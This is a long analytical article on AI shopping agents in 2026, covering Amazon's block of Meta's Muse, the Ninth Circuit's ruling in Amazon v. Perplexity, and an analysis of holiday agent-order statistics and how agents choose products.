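When customers take an assistant's advice but make the purchase themselves, the seller needs the assistant to have information about its products and describe them correctly. The seller doesn't yet need a checkout that AI agents can use. It can also still win or lose the sale on its own pages, where Ana may find that delivery takes three weeks.

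Supporters can also point out that people often distrust new ways of paying at first. Many people who once hesitated to type a card number into a website now do it without much thought. Visa's survey fits this comparison, since far more people accepted an agent's payments when a company they knew managed them. ChatGPT Wallet follows the same approach by hiding the card number and keeping existing card protections for eligible disputes.

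But when people began paying online, they had to trust only the payment, because they still picked the product themselves. To let an agent shop alone, they also have to trust its judgement, and card protections may be little help to someone who receives exactly what the agent ordered and doesn't like it. If people do get used to agents buying for them, they will probably start with products like detergent and dog food, where they already know what they want and a mistake costs little.

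## Amazon's case for setting terms on outside agents

Even if a customer is willing to let an agent order her dog food, the agent needs a shop that will sell to it. Amazon, the largest online retailer in the United States, does not allow Muse to shop on its site, and it went to court to keep out an agent made by the AI company Perplexity.

Amazon set out its position in a November 2025 statement about Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. It argued that apps that buy from other businesses on a customer's behalf should "operate openly" and accept a business's decision about whether to take part. Food delivery apps work this way with restaurants, and online travel agencies with airlines. Amazon also complained that Comet gave customers a much worse shopping experience.

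Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, added a third condition at a conference in November 2026. He said that Amazon might still admit such agents if they offered a "fair exchange of value", according to Herrera (2026) in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*. The phrase could cover a fee, customer data or room for Amazon's advertising. So Amazon doesn't object to agents in principle. Briefly's *Amazon and Perplexity have kicked off the great AI web browser fight* reports that a year earlier Amazon had told investors it expected to "partner with third-party agents" over time.

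A shop can reasonably want to know when software, rather than the customer, is using an account, because an agent inside it can reach her past orders, addresses and stored payment details. The agent can easily identify itself in the user-agent string, a short piece of text that browsers send with every request to name the software making it. But a shop can use the same string to block the agent. If the shop has already refused to take part, an agent that identifies itself will lose access.

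Amazon's comparison with delivery apps also doesn't quite fit. A delivery app lists a restaurant's dishes in its own online shop and takes orders there. Comet's agent shopped in Amazon's store through the customer's own account, more like a friend using a borrowed login. The comparison would fit Muse better if Meta started making money from the sales, and Axios reported at the launch that Meta was looking for ways to earn revenue from commerce.

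### The advertising business

Amazon's advertising brings in $68.6 billion a year by Herrera's figure, nearly a tenth of its revenue. That seems to be the total for 2025, and the business is still growing. Radar Digital's *Amazon and Meta negotiate unblocking of the Muse AI agent* (2026) puts advertising revenue for the most recent 12 months at $78 billion.

Much of this money depends on people looking at Amazon's pages. When Ana searches Amazon for headphones, some of the first results are ones sellers paid to place there. She may click on one, or notice a carrying case and add it to her order. Ben's agent can read the same page, ignore the paid placements and buy only the headphones. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, expected retailers to divide on this point, with Amazon among those that want to keep human attention, which they can sell to advertisers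 and use to suggest extra purchases.

If 1% of the shopping behind those ads moved to agents that ignored them, and revenue fell in proportion, Amazon would lose about $690 million a year. It probably isn't losing nearly that much yet. In October, Jassy told investors that outside agents had not caused the quarter's weaker-than-expected advertising results (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*). He also said that few customers bought through such agents because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient than coming to a retailer directly". If he is right, Amazon is mostly protecting future revenue, and it can bargain over terms before many of its customers depend on an outside agent.

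Amazon also has its own agent to promote. Jassy said that more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping in the past year, and that Americans who used it spent 50% more per order. Alexa may not be the cause, since people may well turn to an assistant when they are already planning a bigger purchase. But when a customer uses Alexa, Amazon decides which products and ads she sees. If she uses Muse, Meta's software makes the first selection and may send her to another shop.

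Amazon was already keeping out other companies' software before Muse existed. By November 2025 it had blocked crawlers tied to Meta, Google and Perplexity, along with OpenAI's training-data crawler. It then blocked the program that fetches live information for ChatGPT's answers, according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). This last block affects shoppers like Ana, who only want a recommendation and would buy the product themselves. Scot Wingo, whose company helps brands prepare for AI agents, told Modern Retail that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet".

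### The dispute over Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026. Muse carries no advertising and shops with its own browser on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, an independent inspection of the app's code found three ways for Muse to check out.

Amazon asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta declined. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reported on 20 September, 12 days after the launch, that Amazon had blocked the agent over security, privacy and transparency concerns. When Muse tries to shop there, Amazon now displays a pop-up window stating that the agent is not authorized.

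TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse captured customers' login details and shopped without disclosing that it was an agent or which company ran it. Amazon also said that Muse's access would break the conditions of use its customers had accepted.

Meta had addressed the first complaint at the launch, saying that users' login details went into secure storage and that the AI never had access to them. SiliconANGLE added that Muse's Sentinel program requests the user's approval whenever no existing policy covers an action. Amazon's and Meta's accounts could both be true, although TechSpot thought that they partly contradicted each other. Meta's system can collect a password and log in with it without passing it to the language model. Amazon would still have reason to worry, because another company would be holding its customers'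 login details. SiliconANGLE also noted that users still have to trust Meta.

None of this answers the complaint about disclosure. Meta could have labelled Muse's requests, but Amazon had already asked it to stay away and would presumably have used the label to block them.

Tiarsmith (2026) reported in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Shopping Bot, So Zuckerberg Cut A Deal* that Meta announced retail partners for Muse within days of the block, and that Amazon was not among them. By October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the agent. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said of retailers that held back, "Not everyone wants to be an early adopter", and added that Meta would agree terms that made sense for each company.

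On 25 November, two months into the block, Herrera reported in *Fortune* that Amazon and Meta had met several times to discuss a deal. People familiar with the talks said the main issues were how to handle search results and advertising. Amazon's executives worried about losing advertising revenue, the quality of the results Muse would show, and a weaker relationship with their customers. The companies also had to settle how Muse would connect to the store, and both chief executives would probably have to approve any agreement. Amazon and Meta declined to comment, and neither had announced a deal by early December.

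Judging by these talks, the security complaints seem easier to resolve than the dispute over advertising. With an approved connection, Muse could identify itself and might not need the customer's Amazon password. But a customer may use an agent partly to avoid sponsored results. Showing them would make Muse less useful to that customer, and if Meta refuses to, Amazon will probably want to be paid in some other way.

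### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity has already tested whether a retailer can use anti-hacking law to keep an agent out. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the federal appeals court's opinion, explains how Perplexity's Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's own computer, like Google's Chrome. When the user gives its agent a shopping task, the agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

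Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this after the launch. Perplexity chose not to identify Comet's agent in the user-agent string. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the alleged access while the case continued.

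Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction on 9 March 2026, after indicating earlier that it was a close call. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon met the $5,000 threshold because its employees had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. Perplexity appealed, and the courts put the order on hold during the appeal.

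In its appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of the law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The judges were less certain. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which it then used to enter Amazon's computers, and said that much of the case depended on "the proper analogy", Stockopedia reported.

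On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. Its reasoning on the CFAA went like this:

1. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and "whoever" means a person or a company. Perplexity's agent is a tool, so it can't break this law itself.
2. The question is therefore whether Perplexity used the tool to access Amazon's computers. To access a computer means to enter it, a definition the judges took from the Supreme Court.
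3. Only the browser on the user's computer communicated with Amazon's servers. Perplexity received screenshots from the user's computer and sent instructions back to it.
4. So the user accessed Amazon's computers, with the agent's help, and Perplexity did not.

The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, though companies can also sue under it. Under Amazon's reading, a customer who used Comet might be guilty of helping Perplexity break in, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended that.

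Two earlier cases were of limited help. In one, the Ninth Circuit had held the social media company Power Ventures liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. That is fairly close to what Amazon accused Perplexity of, but the court had simply assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. In the other, a lower court had cleared a browser extension that passively copied data Facebook had already sent to its users. Perplexity's agent does more, since it actively moves around the site.

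California's law defines access more broadly, but it also applies to the person responsible for the access, so Amazon's claim under it was likely to fail for the same reason.

Amazon's witnesses said that the agent might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, but the appeals court found this harm abstract. The judges also thought it unclear how far customers would hold the agent responsible for a worse experience, since the customers had chosen to use it. Perplexity argued that Amazon's own security expert had been unable to fully reproduce the risks that other researchers had described. Only one of the risks the expert listed involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. This weakens Amazon's security case against Comet, though we can infer little from it about Muse, which stores passwords differently.

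### What the ruling leaves open

The Ninth Circuit decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these two laws, given the evidence so far. The case has gone back to the lower court. The law firm Cooley's summary, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), warns that an agent would carry more legal risk if it didn't use the customer's computer as a relay.

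Muse appears to be an agent of that kind. Comet's browser runs on the customer's laptop, but Muse's runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so one of Meta's computers contacts the shop. Meta could reply that the customer controls the virtual machine and is in effect borrowing it. No court has decided between these readings, and the same question applies to any other agent that browses from its maker's servers.

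Amazon can also rely on its terms of service, which the judges expressly left intact. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Ropes & Gray, lists breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone else's property) as claims that remain available.

It also describes how valuable such claims can be. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public profiles from LinkedIn was not unauthorized access under the CFAA. But a judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

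Contract claims may be more awkward for Amazon. Comet's users accepted Amazon's terms when they opened their accounts, so the most direct way to enforce those terms is against Amazon's own customers, and few retailers would want to suspend customers over purchases.

The ruling doesn't require Amazon to serve agents. Less than seven weeks after losing the appeal, Amazon blocked Muse by technical means. Andreessen Horowitz saw the effect when it tested checkout on Amazon. Grok Bot reached the cart in every run, while Muse, Instinct and Dots were blocked in every attempt.

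### The case for a helper of the customer's choice

Perplexity argues that customers should be free to choose who helps them shop. Its spokesperson Jesse Dwyer compared Amazon's policy to a store that only lets people hire a personal shopper who works for the store. In a statement that Briefly reproduced, Dwyer said such a helper is a "sales associate" rather than a personal shopper.

Much of this is convincing. If Ana asked her brother to log in and order the headphones for her, few people would think he had broken into Amazon. In court, Perplexity compared its agent to Apple's Safari browser, which can already fill in a customer's address and card number at checkout. The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, argued that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Amazon also still gets the order. Perplexity presented agents as a natural extension of the good products,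 low prices and fast delivery that made Amazon popular, in a blog post quoted in PYMNTS's *Amazon and Perplexity Clash Over Use of Third-Party AI Shopping Agents*.

Unlike Safari, though, a shopping agent can pick the headphones, and unlike Ana's brother, it can do so for millions of people. The company that runs such an agent can redirect a great deal of spending by changing how it searches, and the company can have interests of its own. Muse, for example, usually looks in Meta's catalogue first, so the customer has much less say over where her agent looks than over which agent she uses.

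The argument for free choice also doesn't justify hiding the agent. Ana's brother has no particular reason to conceal who he is. Perplexity had a reason, since Amazon would have blocked its agent, but that is an objection to the blocking. It would be fairer for shops to ask for disclosure if they agreed not to turn agents away merely for being agents.

Other businesses also have an interest in the answer. Trade groups for retailers, airlines and news publishers filed briefs in the Perplexity case. A news site that relies on advertising has much the same worry as Amazon about software that reads its pages for people.

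### Why other retailers let Muse in

Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy have agreed to work with Muse, probably because of how they make money and compete with Amazon.

Shopify has the simplest choice. It earns most of its money from merchants' subscriptions and payment processing, so an order from Muse is worth about as much to it as one from a person. Many of its merchants are also small shops that few people would think to visit directly, but that an agent searching for a customer might find.

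Walmart and Best Buy also sell ads on their websites, so advertising alone can't explain why they chose differently from Amazon. But they have much less advertising revenue to protect, and more customers to win. While Amazon keeps Muse out, the agent can bring the two retailers orders that might otherwise go to Amazon. Zuckerberg said in October that the average purchase through Muse was over $200, which should appeal to an electronics chain like Best Buy.

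Amazon can refuse outside agents for longer than most retailers could because so many people go straight to its site. But people who start by asking Muse for a phone charger may get used to buying other things elsewhere too.

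## How much agents buy

Amazon's ban on Muse costs it little if agents buy little. Figures from the 2026 holiday season, the first with Muse, can be used to argue that agents buy a lot or that they buy little. AI traffic to American shops nearly doubled, agent orders on one large network rose 197-fold, and agents placed about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders. These figures can all be right because the first measures visits, the second measures growth in orders, and the third measures agents' share of orders.

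Some figures cover AI referrals, like Ana's visit. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) counts these by tracking clicks on links. Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026) reports a similar figure from Salesforce, and Moore and Moore's first article cites one from Shopify.

Others, including HUMAN Security, measure agent traffic. Cheq, a cybersecurity company that verifies shopping agents, and commercetools, whose software runs online shops, have newer figures. Cheq appears in Angelo (2026), *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*, and Lagonsin (2026) reported commercetools' data in *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*.

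The rest count orders placed by agents, like Ben's. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) (Black Friday and Cyber Monday) counts those placed with merchants that use Forter to screen orders for fraud. Stripe counts those made through Link, the wallet Muse uses. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) takes Stripe's total from the *New York Times*.

| Counts | Source | Period | Result | Sample | What the source sells |
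|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI referrals | Shopify | First quarter of 2026 | Visits up eightfold, orders from AI searches up nearly thirteenfold | Shops on its platform | Shop software and checkouts |
| AI referrals | Adobe | 30 November 2026 | Visits up 91% in a year | US retail sites | Analytics and marketing software |
| AI referrals | Salesforce, via Agile Brand Guide | Late November 2026 | AI traffic up 67% | United States | Shop software and AI assistants for retailers |
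| Agent traffic | HUMAN Security | 2025 | Up 7,851% | Its customers' sites | Protection against bots |
| Agent traffic | Cheq | 45 days to mid-October 2026 or earlier | Up 100-fold | Traffic it monitors | Verification of agents |
| Agent traffic | commercetools | Black Week 2026 | Up fourfold in a month | Shops on its platform, worldwide | Shop software |
| Agent orders | Forter | 26–30 November 2026 | 197 times the 2025 peak season | Merchants on its network, worldwide | Fraud checks, including for agent orders |
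| Agent orders | Stripe | 27–30 November 2026 | $20 million | Purchases that agents completed through Link | Payment services, including for agents |

All eight companies sell to retailers, and most would gain if retailers worried more about agents. Forter's *Agentic Commerce*, for example, promotes tools for accepting agents' orders under the line "Agents are the new shopper". This incentive is no reason to think the counts are false, but it may help explain why nearly all are growth rates, which look impressive at this stage, when agents' share of total orders would look tiny.

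### People who arrive from AI answers

Shopify's orders from AI searches grew faster than its AI visits. If the two counts cover the same people, a visit became about 60% more likely to end in an order. Agents themselves placed far too few orders to produce the extra revenue Shopify earned in a later quarter, although the headline of PYMNTS's *Shopify Revenue Jumps 32% as Agent-Driven Commerce Surges* (2026) could suggest that they did.

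Adobe forecast the holiday traffic well. In October it expected AI visits to rise 88% on Cyber Monday, according to Sugue (2026), in *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites*, and they rose 91%. The few extra AI visits may just reflect a busier day, since total online spending beat Adobe's forecast by a wider margin, at $15.6 billion instead of $15.1 billion. The trend was also easy to extend because AI traffic had risen every month since Adobe began tracking it in October 2024. Adobe had forecast even faster growth for Thanksgiving (159%) and Black Friday (95%), which seems plausible because AI visits in the weeks before Black Friday more than doubled from a year earlier, according to GeekRadar's *Visits from AI tools to US shops more than doubled* (2026).

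A growth rate doesn't show how much visitors from AI tools spent in total. Americans spent $82.5 billion online in the first 22 days of November, but GeekRadar pointed out that the reported figures didn't include these visitors' share.

Clicks are also a rough measure of influence. If Ana chooses headphones based on ChatGPT's answer and then buys them in the shop's app, her purchase doesn't count as a referral. Her visit does count if she had already chosen the headphones and only asked ChatGPT for a link to the shop.

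Broader measures give much larger numbers. Reuters' *AI helps drive record $11.8 billion in Black Friday online spending* (2025) reported Salesforce's estimate that AI and agents drove $14.2 billion of global sales on Black Friday 2025. Forter defines such "AI-influenced" sales as including any purchase in which AI played a part. Stripe's figure for purchases that agents completed over four days in 2026 is about 700 times smaller, so a retailer who used AI-influenced sales to estimate how much agents buy would badly overestimate it.

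Salesforce's terms make it easy to mistake other purchases for purchases by agents. In July 2026 it announced in a headline that "agentic search" had grown 200%, but the data covered purchases that start in AI chats, and a chat need not involve an agent. Salesforce also reported that its shop software, Agentforce Commerce, powered nearly 61 million orders in Cyber Week 2025, but these were orders on ordinary online shops.

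Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) gives two more figures for 2026, which appear to come from Salesforce. One in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI, and brands with their own "shopper agents" grew sales 69% faster than traditional retailers. These agents are assistants on a brand's own site, so they work for the seller. "69% faster" could mean growth of 8.5% instead of 5%. Brands that can afford to build an assistant may have been growing faster anyway.

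### Why referred visitors buy more

In September 2026, visitors from AI services were 90% more likely to buy than other visitors, and each visit brought in 83% more revenue. Revenue per visit is the purchase rate multiplied by the average order value, so AI visitors' orders were about 4% smaller on average. On Cyber Monday, their purchase rate was 72% higher and their revenue per visit was 103% higher, so by then their orders were about 18% larger.

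Moore and Moore use evidence of this kind to argue that agents will send businesses better customers. But people choose whether to use AI, and those who do may already have been better customers. PYMNTS's *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) found that heavy AI shoppers expected to spend 46% more than average. Someone who has set aside $1,000 for a television has more reason to consult a chatbot than someone who is just browsing, and is also more likely to buy. Visitors from the chatbot would therefore convert better even if it had no effect on either shopper.

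A chatbot can also raise a shop's conversion rate, the share of visits that end in a sale, by keeping away people who wouldn't have bought anything. Suppose 1,000 people are curious about a pair of headphones and 20 of them will buy a pair. If all 1,000 visit the shop, the conversion rate is 2%. If they ask a chatbot first and 500 learn that the headphones won't work with their phone, the shop gets 500 visits and the same 20 sales, so the rate is 4%.

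Adobe's other Cyber Monday figures don't fit this second explanation especially well. Visitors who came from AI chatbots spent 94% more time browsing than other visitors and viewed 47% more pages. People who had already made their choice in the chat would presumably need fewer pages. These visitors look more like keen or careful shoppers, and some may have been checking what the chatbot told them.

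The advantage is also new. In August 2025, visitors from AI services converted 9% worse than others, but by Cyber Monday that year they converted 17% better. AI services may have become much better at matching people with products, but the people using them also changed. Wahba noted that by November 2026, 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task. Averages can't separate these causes, but an experiment could. It would give AI recommendations to some shoppers at random and ordinary search results to the rest, then compare what the two groups spent, including shoppers who never visited the shop.

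### Agents that look around

Agent traffic is the weakest guide to sales because agents mostly browse, as HUMAN Security's 2025 figures showed. Cheq's 100-fold surge followed the release of Muse and Instinct, though Angelo adds that agents were still a small part of the total. On commercetools' platform, personal agents were the main source of the fourfold rise. Some of that increase would have happened in any November, since people shop more then and presumably have their agents shop more too. Shop owners can use such figures to plan server capacity or decide which bots to let in, but not to forecast sales.

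### Which agents place the orders

Less than three months after its launch, Muse placed more than half of the agent orders on Forter's network in the week of Black Friday.

| Agent | Share of agent orders, 23–29 November | Share, 1 September–29 November | Average order, 1 September–29 November | How it checks out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | 53% | 47% | $229 | Shop's own pages |
| Grok | 19% | 15% | $283 | Shop's own pages |
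| ChatGPT | 18% | 25% | $238 | OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol |
| Instinct | 6% | 8% | $230 | Shop's own pages |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2% | 3% | $235 | Shop's own pages |
| Google | 2% | 2% | $116 | Google's Universal Commerce Protocol |

Dots are not listed separately, which is unsurprising because few people could use them before December. The shares cover only agent orders at Forter's merchants, so an agent that did well at shops outside the network, or at shops that block its rivals, would have a different share in another company's data. YipitData's ranking of merchants, for instance, starts from consumer spending.

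Forter first detected Muse in the week of 21 September, about two weeks after its launch. Muse fills in a shop's forms as a person would, so Forter may have counted its earliest orders as human and could still be missing some. Stripe avoids this problem because agents have to request a card from Link, but it sees only the agents that pay through Link.

Muse also changed how agents buy. In the week of 7 September, commerce protocols handled 85% of agent orders on Forter's network, and the rest went through shops' own pages. By the week of 23 November, the protocols' share had fallen to 20%. Total agent orders grew 16-fold between the first week of September and the end of November, so orders through protocols still roughly quadrupled, while orders through shops' own pages rose about 85-fold.

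For four in five agent orders, the shop only had to give the agent access and didn't need a new checkout. This weakens the case for protocols, but Forter still recommends that shops offer one where they can, because ChatGPT's and Google's agents can't buy without it.

Agents' orders on Forter's network averaged $218 from 26 to 30 November, compared with $98 for direct purchases. Agents' purchases through Link averaged $248 from 27 to 29 November, up from $235 in October, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026).

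Expensive orders pull these averages up. Over the 90 days to 29 November, 72% of agent orders on Forter's network cost less than $200, and 4% cost more than $1,000. Travel is part of the reason. Agents' travel orders averaged $509, and flights, trips and lodging made up more than 40% of agents' spending through Link in early and mid-November. But agents' orders for physical goods averaged $249, so travel can't be the whole reason. People may also not bother to brief an agent and approve its proposal for a small purchase, such as a $12 phone case. The $218 and $98 averages cover different purchases by different people, so the gap between them doesn't show that anyone spends more on the same thing because an agent buys it.

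On Black Friday, retail's share of agents' spending through Link rose to 63%. Agents spent 95% more than on the Friday before, with 71% more transactions and 49% more users.

### One order in 6,150

Forter gives a growth multiple for agent orders, and Manic gives a share. The share may well come from Forter's network too. If it does, the two figures should fit together, which is easy to check:

1. Forter approved $9.9 billion of orders from 26 to 30 November. At $98 each, that is about 101 million orders.
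2. If agents placed one in 6,150, they placed about 16,400.
3. That was 197 times as many as in the 2025 peak season, when agents would have placed about 83.
4. Forter's total volume grew 19% in the year, so it would have handled about 85 million orders in 2025. Agents' share would then have been about one in a million.

Multiplying 6,150 by 197 gives an earlier share of one in 1.2 million, which would be right if total orders hadn't grown. Either way, the 197-fold increase is compatible with the tiny share because agents' orders started from almost nothing. With only eighty-three orders across a worldwide network, people testing the technology could have placed many of them.

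Stripe's data provide a check that doesn't depend on where Manic's figure came from. Because agents' orders are larger than average, one order in 6,150 on Forter's network would mean about one dollar in 2,800. Stripe recorded $20 million of agent orders from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, and processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days of 2025. Agents' share was therefore about one dollar in 2,000, or somewhat smaller if Stripe's total grew this year. The two shares are similar even though the companies have different customers and different ways of spotting agents. Even if both companies missed nine agent orders in ten, agents would have placed fewer than one order in 600.

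On 8 December, Stripe made the same spending sound much larger by announcing that agents' purchases through Link had reached 115 times their 1 September level, an annual rate of more than $1 billion. Agents spent $20 million through Link over four days. American shoppers spent that much online about every 70 seconds during Cyber Monday's peak hours, based on Adobe's estimate of about $17.5 million a minute.

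At $248 an order, $20 million is about 80,000 orders. More than 10 million people had set up Muse by October, so even if Muse placed all of those orders, each for a different person, fewer than 1% of its users bought something with it through Link that weekend.

*Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Ndidi Oteh, who runs Accenture's marketing business Accenture Song, said agents made under 1% of American purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday. This is true but a very loose upper bound, since 1% is about 60 times the share Manic reported.

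### What fast growth can predict

Oteh also thinks agents' share of orders could reach 10% next year. That would be a 615-fold increase from the current one order in 6,150, about three times the past year's 197-fold growth. Another 197-fold increase would bring agents to about 3% of orders at the end of 2027. A third is impossible because it would put agents' orders at six times the total for all buyers. Growth therefore has to slow well before then, but the growth rate alone can't be used to predict when.

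Growth in AI referrals has already slowed in percentage terms. By Adobe's measure, AI traffic on Cyber Monday grew 1,373% over two years and 91% in the second, so it grew about 670% in the first. Reuters reported a higher figure, 805%, for Black Friday 2025. AI traffic on Cyber Monday gained about the same number of visits each year, but the growth rate fell because the base was larger.

The starting date matters just as much, because growth from a lower base gives a larger multiple. From early September to late November, agent orders grew 16-fold on Forter's network, while agents' spending through Stripe's Link peaked at 115 times its 1 September level. Part of the difference is that Forter's figure counts orders in a week, while Link's measures dollars at a peak. But Forter was also already recording ChatGPT's orders in early September, whereas Stripe started its count a week before Muse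 came out.

A product launch can greatly change the rate. Forter recorded an 18,510% increase in agent-driven traffic from the day before within hours of ChatGPT Agent's release in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Forter introduces new identity monitoring capabilities for agentic commerce*. ChatGPT Agent placed 2% of agent orders in the last full week of November 2026. If agents as a whole placed one in every 6,150 orders, ChatGPT Agent placed about one in 300,000.

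Repeat purchases are a better guide to the future than the number of people who try an agent once. FinWave Japan reports that 56% of people who bought something through Link with an agent did so a second time, and that 78% of those who had made nine purchases made a tenth. The 78% is less impressive, since anyone who has bought nine things this way obviously likes it. The 56% is quite encouraging and may be too low, because 41% of the people buying with agents during the holiday sales were doing so for the first time, and many of them had hardly had time to buy again.

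Observers disagree on how good these numbers are. Brian Stempeck, whose start-up Evertune tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth "definitely disappointing", which is fair compared with what AI companies promised for this season. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's chief economist, said the company was happy with the growth of "a three-month-old technology". That is also fair, but Stripe will need the new buyers to keep buying in months without Black Friday discounts.

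For most sellers, agents' current share of orders matters more than either opinion. At the rate Manic reported, a shop that takes 50,000 orders a year would receive about eight from agents. Those orders would hardly pay for a new checkout, but they are a good reason to avoid turning agents away by accident and to count agent orders again in a few months.

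## How agents choose between products

Agents have placed few orders so far, but sellers still need to know why an agent would pick their headphones over a competitor's. Moore and Moore's tests and several academic experiments found that agents choose largely by price and reviews, but that a slightly lower price often makes little difference. The results differ on how similar different agents' choices are and whether agents can resist a deal that is too good to be true.

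### The firm's tests

Moore and Moore used 1,270 prompts in their 11,307 runs with Muse, Instinct, Grok Bot and Dots. Some prompts asked for a type of product, like the earlier request for headphones. The rest named the products to choose between, as in "should I use Adobe or Descript to edit this video?"

Their partner, The Prompting Company, helps brands get AI systems to choose them. It benefits if readers accept one of the article's main lessons, that a seller can change what an agent picks. The customers the article names are mostly technology companies, such as Databricks, Cloudflare and Snapchat. None makes the hairdryers or design software in the examples below.

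Only Muse fully exposes its research logs, so it gives the clearest view of how an agent builds a shortlist. It usually starts with Meta's catalogue, from which it takes at most 50 products. When it also searches with a browser, it looks at three product pages on average. Ben's agent may therefore choose headphones after reading fewer pages than Ben would have, though he probably wouldn't have compared 50 listings.

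When a request is broad, agents tend to return to the same default picks. One added detail can change the result:

| Request | What the agents picked |
|---|---|
| Shark FlexStyle or Dyson Airwrap hairdryer | Shark, the cheaper one, in 91% of runs |
| The same, for fine or color-treated hair | Dyson in 51% |
| The same, for daily use | Dyson in 88% |
| General graphic design software | Canva in 78%, Adobe in none |
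| The same, with professional-level output | Adobe in every run |

When given no further details, the agents concluded from reviews that the Shark performed about as well as the Dyson for less money. When given extra needs, they considered features such as weight, maximum temperature and noise, which made Dyson's higher price easier to justify. Dyson won only 51% of these runs, but that was up from at most 9%.

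Daily use is an odd thing to treat as a special need, because many people who buy a hairdryer use it most days. Whether they mention this is largely chance. Ana could type the short request and get the Shark, while her sister, who has the same hair and habits, could add that she dries her hair most mornings and get the Dyson. An agent with a good memory might already have this information. Default picks may therefore matter most for people who have just installed an agent, because it has little other information about them.

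An agent also has to choose where to buy. When two retailers charged the same price, agents chose the one with the better return policy in 86% of tests, EconoTimes reports. In 275 other comparisons between a cheaper seller and a more trusted one, agents recommended the trusted seller 72% of the time. Discounts below 10% didn't change the choice, and agents avoided the cheaper seller once the discount passed 50%.

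Suppose a trusted shop sells the headphones for $150. By these results, an unfamiliar shop gains nothing by charging $140 and loses the sale by charging $70, so its best chance is a price in between. The trusted sellers won about 198 of the 275 comparisons, and the cheaper ones won the other 77. If the two thresholds held strictly, all 77 came from discounts between 10% and 50%. A test with more discounts in that range would have produced a figure lower than 72%, so 72% is not a general rate at which agents choose trusted sellers over cheaper ones.

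### Why four agents might agree

When an agent picked a product, at least one of the other three picked it too 73% of the time. In nearly a quarter of cases, all four agents chose the same top product.

Agents that choose independently can produce both numbers. For example, each agent might have a 70% chance of picking the same headphones and a 6% chance of picking each of five rivals.

1. All four pick the favourite with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%.
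2. If one agent picks the favourite, the chance that at least one of the other three does too is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%.
3. If one agent picks a rival, the chance that at least one of the others picks the same rival is 1 − 0.94³, or 17%.
4. The overall chance of a match is 0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 17%, or 73%.

Other patterns would fit too. For example, the agents might always agree on a quarter of requests, where one product dominates, and agree much less often on the rest.

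The agents lean towards the same products, but their agreement doesn't show why. They may have similar tastes or rely on the same reviews, or one product may be the best buy. Moore and Moore suggest that the other agents search as narrowly as Muse does, but narrow searches alone wouldn't make agents agree. If four agents each looked at three random product pages, they would rarely see the same headphones. For narrow searches to produce agreement, the agents would also have to look in the same places, and Muse usually starts in a catalogue owned by Meta.

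There are good reasons to expect agents to have similar tastes. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that developers train the leading models on largely overlapping text with similar methods, and that these models tend to reproduce average patterns instead of the variety of human preferences. In the experiments in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models' choices were much more alike than people's, even when nothing rewarded agreement. But that paper measured agreement between copies of the same model, whereas the firm compared agents from four companies.

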